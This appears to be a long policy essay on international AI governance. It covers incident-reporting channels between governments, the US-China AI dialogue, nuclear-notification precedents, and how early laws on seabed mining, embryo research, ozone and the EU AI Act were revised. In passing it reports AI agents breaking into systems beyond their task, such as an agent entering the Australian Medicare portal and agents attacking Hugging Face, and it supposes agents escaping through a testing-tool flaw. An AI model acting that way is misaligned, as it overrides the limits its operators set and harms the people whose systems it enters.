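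Small countries would have more influence if they acted together. Suppose 20 governments adopted the same reporting duty and appointed one office to receive reports for all of them. A developer would file once instead of 20 times, and one that refused would lose access to 20 markets. The office could forward each report to the countries concerned and keep staff on duty all night, which few small governments could afford on their own. The 20 countries behind the September statement would be an obvious starting group, and the EU's reporting rules already cover several of them.

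The American government could still obstruct this arrangement by classifying details of an incident or forbidding a company to send them abroad. It would have a plausible reason if the report described a weakness in American infrastructure. The 20 governments could not overrule that decision, but they could insist that a company tell any victim within days that its agent had been inside the victim's systems. Australia needed to know at least that much in August, and OpenAI could have said so without revealing anything about the United States.

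## Communicating AI risk between governments

Incident reports cover events that have already happened. Governments also need to discuss AI risk when nothing has gone wrong, and they may need to talk within minutes when something is going wrong and nobody knows why. Governments need different institutions for these conversations.

| Function | Time available | What it depends on | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
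| Shared scientific assessment | Months | Experts whom many governments trust | Two international reports and a network of national institutes |
| Warning of a coming danger | Days or weeks | Willingness to reveal what one knows | Scattered promises and reporting duties |
| Direct contact in an emergency | Minutes or hours | Someone awake with authority to answer | A US-China channel, announced in September 2026 |

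### Scientific assessment in normal times

The International AI Safety Report, which described the "evidence dilemma", grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD have each nominated an adviser. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well people can manage them, but it does not recommend policies. The second full edition came out in February 2026, after two short updates prompted by how quickly AI was changing. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

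The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American objections. In a preliminary report presented in Geneva in July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). A brief in November covered testing AI in more languages. allAfrica (2026) reports that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. English-only safety tests could miss these problems.

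The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that 170 countries attended. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay complain in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks. They want a formal way to bring the panel's evidence into the negotiations before the Dialogue meets again in May 2027. But the panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, so the panel cannot assess the systems most likely to start a conflict between two countries.

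National AI institutes can test models themselves instead of relying on published research. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, partly to make their tests comparable. In an early exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method changed the results. Comparable tests are useful because two governments that get different scores for the same model may disagree about whether it poses any danger. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member, so the network mainly helps friendly governments understand one another.

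### Warning of a coming danger

A warning concerns harm that has not happened yet. A developer might find that its new model can break into software used by hospitals everywhere, or thieves might copy a model's weights. Other governments would then have a few days or weeks to prepare.

*Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, from The Future Society, summarises a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. It recommends that international bodies build shared collections of incident reports so that analysts can spot a pattern of harm before it spreads. For instance, if agents from three developers escaped through the same flaw in a widely used testing tool, each government might see only one odd event, but analysts using the shared collection would see all three. Past incidents cannot reveal a danger that has no precedent, so a government would have to warn others of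 such a danger based on test results.

Governments have good reasons to keep such test results to themselves. Telling a rival that an American model can disable a certain kind of power station reveals both a vulnerability in those stations and a way to attack them. Companies may find it easier to warn one another about less sensitive threats. Before the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, American officials reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Neither government mentioned this in its announcement after the summit.

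### When a failure looks like an attack

OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal while researching medical spending. If a similar agent had instead entered a Chinese electricity company's control system and cut off power to a city, Chinese investigators would have found a skilled intrusion from American computers and no ransom demand. They might well have concluded that the American government was responsible. American officials might have been unable to correct them, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach.

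*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated policy brief, warns that either country could mistake a small AI failure for a deliberate act. No government is publicly known to have made this mistake about AI. The Australian case is a poor test of this danger because Australia is an American ally and had heard OpenAI's explanation before it began to investigate.

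In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American missile launched from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin had opened his nuclear briefcase before officers established that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had notified Russia of the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews. A warning about AI could also fail to reach the people who need it, as OpenAI's email to a rarely checked Australian inbox nearly did.

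The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recalls that the Soviet embassy in Washington had to hand its telegrams to a messenger and hope he went straight to the telegraph office. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ruhl wants the United States and China to create an equivalent for AI before they have a similar crisis.

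### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, notes that they held no further official dialogue for more than two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

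On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a way of communicating, not a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although these were what China most wanted to reopen. That probably made an agreement easier, because neither side had to give up anything valuable.

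Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The Chinese government confirmed the agreement in nearly the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither text repeats Bessent's limit to national security events or gives another definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

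It is also unclear how the channel fits with other contacts between the two countries. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an AI-controlled Chinese drone strayed towards an American ship, officials would need to know at once whether to use the military line or the AI channel. An exercise could settle this in an afternoon, which would be much better than settling it during an emergency.

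A communication channel between governments is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. The two countries have had a military maritime agreement since 1998, under which officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI dialogue informed by that experience. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Regular meetings do build habits, but they can be among the first things a government cancels when relations get worse. China called off the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

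### What Shenzhen put in writing

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details.

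Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi inconsistently. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Reuters quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a ship's automatic missile defences, which may have to fire faster than a person can decide, but the second would not. The two governments would have had to choose between them in a written text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

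Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement earlier, in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting. Each can therefore quote the agreement to the other, although this does not guarantee that either will comply.

Keeping a person involved in military decisions would help in the imagined blackout, because someone would have to think before retaliating. But that person would still need to know whether the blackout was an accident, and the Shenzhen understanding provides no new way to find out.

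### The nuclear notification convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away set off radiation alarms, and Soviet television acknowledged the accident that evening. On 26 September, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later.

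The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and must notify the IAEA too. The first notice gives the time, the place and the nature of the accident. The state must then promptly supply what it knows about:

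- the cause and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount and composition of the release
- the weather, which affects where the material will go
- measurements of radiation in the environment
- measures to protect people nearby

The reporting country must send updates, and answer other countries' questions as far as reasonably practicable. Every member must name a contact point that is available around the clock.

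The table compares the convention with the US-China channel and with the undated brief's proposal for one.

| | Nuclear convention | US-China channel, as announced | Undated proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may affect safety in another country | "Incidents", not defined | Serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or over an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure |
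| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None announced | 48 hours |
| First recipient | Affected states and the IAEA | The other government | The other government's existing secure contact point |
| Legal force | Binding | None announced | Voluntary |

The proposal is more precise than the official agreement, but its triggers do not fit the danger well. A $200,000 loss could result from an ordinary commercial dispute, while an agent that entered a missile warning system and did no damage would not count. 48 hours is far too long if officials are already deciding whether to retaliate. A better trigger would be any AI failure that the other country could reasonably mistake for an attack.

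Governments adopted the convention five months after Chernobyl, partly because much of the groundwork already existed. The disaster created the political will, but experts took much of the text from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in January 1985, and finished the draft in less than four weeks. The IAEA had existed since 1957 and could receive the notices. AI has no equivalent agency, and would need one, or at least a willing substitute, before a similar treaty could work as quickly.

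Since 1986 the convention has been more useful for keeping governments in contact than for exposing secretive ones. The IAEA runs a secure website for notices and regularly rehearses emergencies with its members. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan sent the agency frequent reports, but other governments complained of gaps. South Korea objected that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without warning Seoul.

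In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no country said it was responsible. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied it. The levels in other countries were too low to harm anyone, so even an admission might not have shown a breach of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires states to report an accident only if it could cause harm across a border, so they can stay silent about smaller ones. The state that caused the accident is also the first to judge whether it could cause such harm.

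### Proposals for a standing body

The leaders' call from Finland and Norway proposes an international institution that would, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text, published by the President of Finland, does not specify the thresholds or who would measure them. Convening states is the most original part of the proposal because it would bring governments together before an accident, but it would depend on the evidence that is hardest to interpret. If a developer and an outside evaluator disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold, the institution would need a rule for calling the meeting anyway. The simplest rule would let any small group of members demand a meeting.

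Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has put forward the idea of "technology stability". The phrase recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, including the United States and China. The board has no founding treaty and cannot compel its members to act. Instead, members agree on standards and review one another's rules, and the board publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

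A board for AI modeled on the Financial Stability Board could start quickly, since no parliament would have to ratify it, and its members could discuss dangers in private. But the Financial Stability Board relies on national regulators who already inspect banks. The United States has no regulator with comparable powers over AI developers, so its representative might have little to report. The Financial Stability Board's current chair, Andrew Bailey, has warned G20 finance ministers about AI because so many financial institutions depend on the same few models and cloud providers. The existing board could therefore handle that risk without waiting for a new one.

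The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made the broadest proposal on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. In the call he announced there, as quoted by allAfrica, he was more cautious and asked member states only to "begin discussions". The call lists shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone.

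The next day, the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that the UN's existing bodies should be used for this work. The scientific panel would give every country the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue would give each a voice (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet his deadline.

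Nuclear history suggests that a year is enough for only part of his list. In 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. A notification agreement puts little burden on a country until it has an accident, whereas safety standards can cost its industry money every year. If Guterres's successor negotiates everything as one package, arguments over standards and oversight could delay a notification agreement that governments might otherwise sign. It would be better to negotiate notification separately and first.

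Small countries have another reason to want a practical measure soon. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the summit that a government buying access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency. A contract could provide for this without a treaty. Such a clause would not stop an agent attacking from abroad, but it would let a government act on a failure at home before deciding whether to believe the developer's explanation.

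### Would rivals tell the truth?

Sceptics doubt that rivals will report honestly if nobody can check. The best evidence comes from biological weapons. The 1972 convention that banned them had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly continued its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. An honest report would have revealed the banned programme, and a government whose secret military AI escaped would have a similar reason to lie.

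AI accidents are also harder for other states to verify than nuclear ones. Radiation readings in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident within about two days, and a state has less to gain from silence when it knows its neighbours can measure radiation. The victim of an AI agent can often see what the agent did, but not who built it or what they told it to do. For example, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI worked it out.

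R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that talks can drift towards enforceable limits, which rivals could exploit to catch up with American companies. Its examples are the biological weapons convention and the 1922 treaty limiting battleships. This is a reason to keep a notification agreement separate from limits on development. Separating them would also make the agreement easier to reach. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former American diplomat says earlier talks turned into airings of grievances, but still favours talking. So does Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who thinks nothing can replace direct contact between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first".

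An unverified notice can be useful even to a government that expects some lies. In the imagined blackout, suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance of a deliberate attack. They believe the United States would send a notice after 90% of real accidents, but would also send a false one to disguise 30% of its attacks. When a notice arrives, the chance of an attack is

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%.

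The notice has cut their suspicion by more than half, although they don't fully trust it. If they thought an attacker would be just as likely to send one, their suspicion would stay at 30%. The sceptics are therefore right about a channel that carries only reassurances. A notice is more convincing if it identifies the agent and includes some of its activity logs and instructions for blocking it, because an attacker who sent these details would be giving up the attack.

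With the same numbers, having a channel also creates a danger. If no notice comes, the chance of an attack rises to 75%, because the officials expected to be told about an accident. But the American government may be silent only because the developer has not noticed what its agent did. If the officials knew that American developers missed so many accidents that a notice would follow only 40% of them, silence would raise the chance of an attack only from 30% to 33%. A notice would also reassure them less, lowering the chance only to about 24%.

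How well the channel works therefore depends partly on American and Chinese domestic law. If developers must check their agents' activity daily and report any break-in at once, their government will have accurate information to share. Until both countries have such rules, a government that finds an unexplained agent in its systems should also be able to use the channel to ask whether the agent belongs to the other country. The other government should have to reply within an hour, even if only to say that it does not know and has started to look.

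## Do early frameworks get corrected, or do they harden?

Most arguments for legislating early assume that a government can correct its first law later. If first versions usually harden, as the internet's early protocols did, the case for waiting is much stronger. AI law is too young to provide much evidence. But governments have regulated deep-sea mining, human embryos and threats to the ozone layer for at least 36 years, and in each case they began before the technology arrived or before they understood the danger well.

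### A mining law without mines

Manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of ore, cover large areas of the deep ocean floor. In the 1960s the American engineer John Mero predicted that companies would soon mine them at a profit. Developing countries feared that a few rich countries would take everything, and in 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed outside national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Governments wrote this principle into the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. By then companies had lifted nodules in trials, but nobody had mined them commercially.

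Part XI of the convention created the International Seabed Authority to license miners and share the proceeds. It also set detailed rules for the future industry:

- An applicant had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.
- A miner could have to sell its technology to the Enterprise.
- Each contractor would pay $1 million a year, even before it produced anything.
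- All seabed mines together could at first supply only about five years' growth in world nickel consumption, plus 60% of later growth.

The nickel limit was meant to protect countries with mines on land. If consumption had started at 700,000 tonnes and grown by 3% a year, the first seabed mines could have produced about 111,000 tonnes a year between them.

These rules assumed that mining would begin soon and earn enough to bear the costs, but metal prices were weak in the 1980s, and the industry is still exploring, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Deep-Sea Mining Governance and the Role of Geneva*. President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of Part XI, and Britain and West Germany stayed out too. By November 1993, 60 countries had ratified it, nearly all of them developing ones. Those ratifications brought it into force a year later, without most of the countries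 that had the technology or could pay for the Authority.

The convention called for a conference to review the mining rules 15 years after commercial production began, but production has never begun. The UN secretary-general started informal talks instead, and in July 1994, less than four months before the convention came into force, governments adopted a second treaty. Although its official purpose was to implement Part XI, the treaty removed the production limit, the compulsory technology sales and the $1 million fee, and let the Authority grow only as its work required. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the largest economy, the United States, which cannot take the seat because it has not ratified the convention.

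The correction took 12 years, and it was probably easier because there were no mines. No company had built a business on the old rules, so nobody lost money when those rules changed.

Governments have found it harder to agree as mining has come closer. The 1994 treaty lets a country that sponsors a would-be miner ask the council to finish its mining code within two years. Nauru made that request in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023 without a code. In July 2026 the council delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority's annual session then ended without agreement, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

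The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) counts 31 exploration contracts and more than 40 governments that want to delay mining until they know more about the environmental risks. The center, which campaigns against mining, also objects that the United States has begun licensing mining outside the International Seabed Authority. Two contractors have taken the Authority to court, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the case as the first contentious proceedings before the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

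The missing code is partly deliberate, since many governments are in no hurry to allow mining. But the two-year rule also failed because it was unclear what would happen if the council missed the deadline. The council still had to consider an application, but governments disagreed about whether it would have to approve one. A deadline for revising an AI threshold would need a clearer default, such as the regulator's proposed number taking effect.

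### The 14-day rule

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory. Britain had no law on what scientists could do with embryos created this way, and in 1982 the government appointed the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. At the time, according to Greely's *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022), nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days.

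The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) conceded that no single stage of development was biologically decisive, but the committee wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Some groups proposed stopping research when the embryo begins to implant in the womb, at about six days. Others proposed allowing it until shortly before day 22 or 23, when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord begins to close. The committee chose 14 days, just before the "primitive streak" forms at about day 15. It treated the formation of the streak as the start of the embryo's individual development. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that the embryo can no longer become twins by that stage.

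In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) reports finding a paper in government archives that helps to explain the choice. Officials wrote it for the committee in 1983. They observed that many proposed limits came from practical matters, such as how long scientists could then keep an embryo alive, and warned that "a breakthrough in technology" could overturn the reasons for them. A limit based on a stage in the embryo's own development, such as the primitive streak, did not have this weakness. Limits based on training compute do have it, but the American states' definition of a catastrophe by deaths and damage is more like the primitive streak.

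The choice was unpopular. In the correspondence that Franklin found, 284 letters objected to embryo experiments and only eight supported IVF. Seven of the committee's 16 members dissented over research. Parliament could have banned embryo research, but it chose to permit it in defined circumstances, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set the 14-day limit and created the HFEA, the licensing authority that the committee had wanted.

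Some of the committee's forecasts were wrong. It thought that testing a few cells from an embryo for inherited disease was unlikely to become feasible "for some considerable time", but doctors reported the first pregnancies using this technique in 1990. The mistake did little damage because clinics needed a licence for any treatment that created embryos outside the body, predicted or not.

A more serious mistake was in the Act's definition of an embryo, which included the words "where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the ProLife Alliance, argued that human embryos made this way fell outside the Act. He won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords, according to the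 House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report*. BioNews' *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law* quotes an appeal judge's reasoning that Parliament would certainly have included cloning if it had known of the technique in 1990.

Judges kept this definition workable by interpreting it according to its purpose, but between the first two rulings Parliament had to rush through a separate ban on cloning babies. Courts could do much less to correct a numerical threshold. A judge could not read 10^26 operations as 10^25 on the grounds that the legislature would have chosen the lower number had it known more.

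Parliament has changed much of the law around the 14-day limit. Regulations in 2001 allowed research into serious disease, opening the way for work on embryonic stem cells, and a 2008 act rewrote the definition of an embryo. Franklin credits the law's resilience partly to the fact that it began as a practical compromise instead of an absolute principle. It kept enough public confidence for Parliament to reopen it, whereas she sees Germany's law as rigid, with shrinking public support for the principles behind it.

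Other parts have aged badly. In *Modernising fertility law* (2023), the HFEA complains that it cannot fine clinics and must inspect every one at least every two years, however well the clinic complies. The number of IVF patients had grown from about 6,000 in 1991 to nearly 52,000 in 2021, most of them paying privately. The regulator asked for greater discretion and a law that could accommodate new science. An undated opinion piece on PoliticsHome says the government had not formally responded.

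The 14-day limit has never changed, and only Parliament can change it. It began to matter in 2016, when two teams, one American and one British, kept embryos alive almost that long and then ended their experiments, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* recounts. In 2024 the HFEA proposed allowing research up to 28 days, case by case, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30 days, under strict conditions.

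Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the rule was ever much of a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that it hardly restricted anyone when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists began asking for an extension once they could reach the limit. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence should take this seriously, because a legislature can most easily forbid what nobody can yet do, but the ban has little effect until somebody can, which is when the pressure to lift it begins.

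Still, the 14-day limit has held for the ten years since scientists first approached it. A ban is relatively easy to maintain in embryo research, because each British laboratory needs a licence and nobody expects to earn billions from growing embryos for longer. An AI company close to superintelligence would have far more reason to resist a ban.

### An almost empty treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere. There they would break down and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. By 1985 scientists had a plausible theory but little direct evidence of damage. In the Vienna Convention that March, governments promised to cooperate on research, share data and take "appropriate measures". They did not limit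 any chemicals, but they agreed on how to add binding protocols later.

Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had shown conclusively that CFCs were the cause. The protocol required developed countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

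Halving was not enough, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and their concentration would have kept rising. But the protocol's negotiators had expected to revise it, and had given governments two ways to do so. If members could not reach consensus on tightening the limits for chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could do it. The new limits would bind every member six months after formal notice, without national parliaments having to ratify them. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. Panels of experts also had to assess the evidence at least every four years.

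Members used the quick procedure almost at once. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996. The treaty's success caused another problem, because some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added those chemicals to the protocol, although they do no significant harm to the ozone layer.

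This is the best precedent for passing a framework first and adding the rules later, but the design only partly explains its success. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Governments copied much of the design for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol in 1997, but global emissions kept growing. Replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive than replacing CFCs.

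The ozone treaties also had an unusually stable subject. A molecule of CFC-11 is the same today as it was in 1985, so nobody has to redefine it. Scientists can also measure it by sampling the air, a method that can't detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions and later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

### The EU AI Act's two corrections

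When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, AI systems that screened job applicants or recognised faces were already in use, and people had documented their errors. The Commission therefore sorted systems by purpose. Large language models also existed, but few people outside the field had used one. A model that can write a poem, a legal brief or a computer virus has no single purpose, so it did not fit the scheme.

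The EU corrected its AI Act before finishing it. A week after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the member states adopted a negotiating position that covered general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed specific duties for foundation models. France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 imposed some duties on providers of all general-purpose models and further duties on providers of models above a compute threshold.

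The EU's slowness helped here. If it had passed the Commission's text within a year, the new law would have left out the most important AI products of the decade. But this was mostly luck, since ChatGPT could as easily have appeared a month after the final vote.

The second correction came after the Act was in force, when the standards and national authorities for high-risk systems were running late. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would have made the start of the high-risk duties conditional. They would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the guidance they needed, or on fixed final dates if those came first. Legislators dropped the condition and kept the final dates, which companies could plan around more easily.

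| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
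| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the Digital Omnibus changes the first formal amendments to the EU AI Act. They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the EU did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. The date for the new ban comes from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

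The EU can revise its AI law quickly. It passed the Omnibus in less than eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The Omnibus mostly relaxed the law. Besides moving the deadlines, it replaced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support staff training in AI. The ban was the main change that made the law stricter.

Some effects of the delay will also outlast it. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can go on selling the same design without the new duties. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The delay gave companies 16 more months to qualify for this exemption.

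The Omnibus did not address the exemption for testing before release, the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

### What went with successful revision

| Law | Adopted | First major change | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining rules | 1982 | 1994 | Industrial countries refused to join |
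| Ozone convention | 1985 | 1987 | Growing evidence of ozone loss |
| British embryo law | 1990 | 2001 | Interest in stem cells |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 2026 | Standards were late and a deadline was close |

The revisions that worked best could be made without reopening the whole law. Ozone negotiators could tighten a limit by vote, and British ministers could add permitted purposes for research by regulation, with Parliament's approval. The seabed negotiators had put their production formula in the treaty itself, so removing it took a second treaty.

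Even an easy procedure works only if somebody uses it. The European Commission has been slow to use its power over the AI Act's compute threshold. The ozone treaty's members received expert assessments at fixed intervals and had regular meetings where they could act on them. California's yearly review of its definitions is similar to those assessments, but legislators don't have to vote on the results.

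Financial incentives affected whether rules became stricter or weaker. CFC producers could profit from a stricter treaty, while companies facing the EU's high-risk duties saved money from a delay. Most AI developers are in the same position as those companies, so a law that is easy to revise may mainly become weaker. A legislature could guard against this by letting an agency tighten rules within limits while reserving for itself the power to relax them. People who think the original law was too strict would reasonably call that unfair, and an expiry date on the agency's additions would partly address their objection.

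These cases can refute the claim that early laws always harden, since that takes only one good counterexample, but they cannot show how often early laws get corrected. The ozone treaties are famous because they succeeded. A selection that included, say, the American law on home taping or the Medicare payment formula would look worse.

Four cases are also too few to identify what caused success. Suppose six features have no effect on whether a law gets corrected, and each is present in half of all laws. A given feature then has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the outcome in all four cases. The chance that at least one of the six does so is 1 − (15/16)^6, or about 32%, and that feature would look like an explanation. It is somewhat more credible that flexible procedures played a role, because the documents show people using them, but the climate treaties are a reason not to expect too much from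 them.

Speed is the largest difference between AI and the older cases. British scientists took 26 years to approach the 14-day limit, and seabed mining has still not started. Even the ozone treaty's first binding limits came two and a half years after the convention, longer than an AI model now stays at the frontier. Of the older procedures, only the one for tightening ozone limits, with its six months' notice, comes close to being fast enough for an AI threshold.
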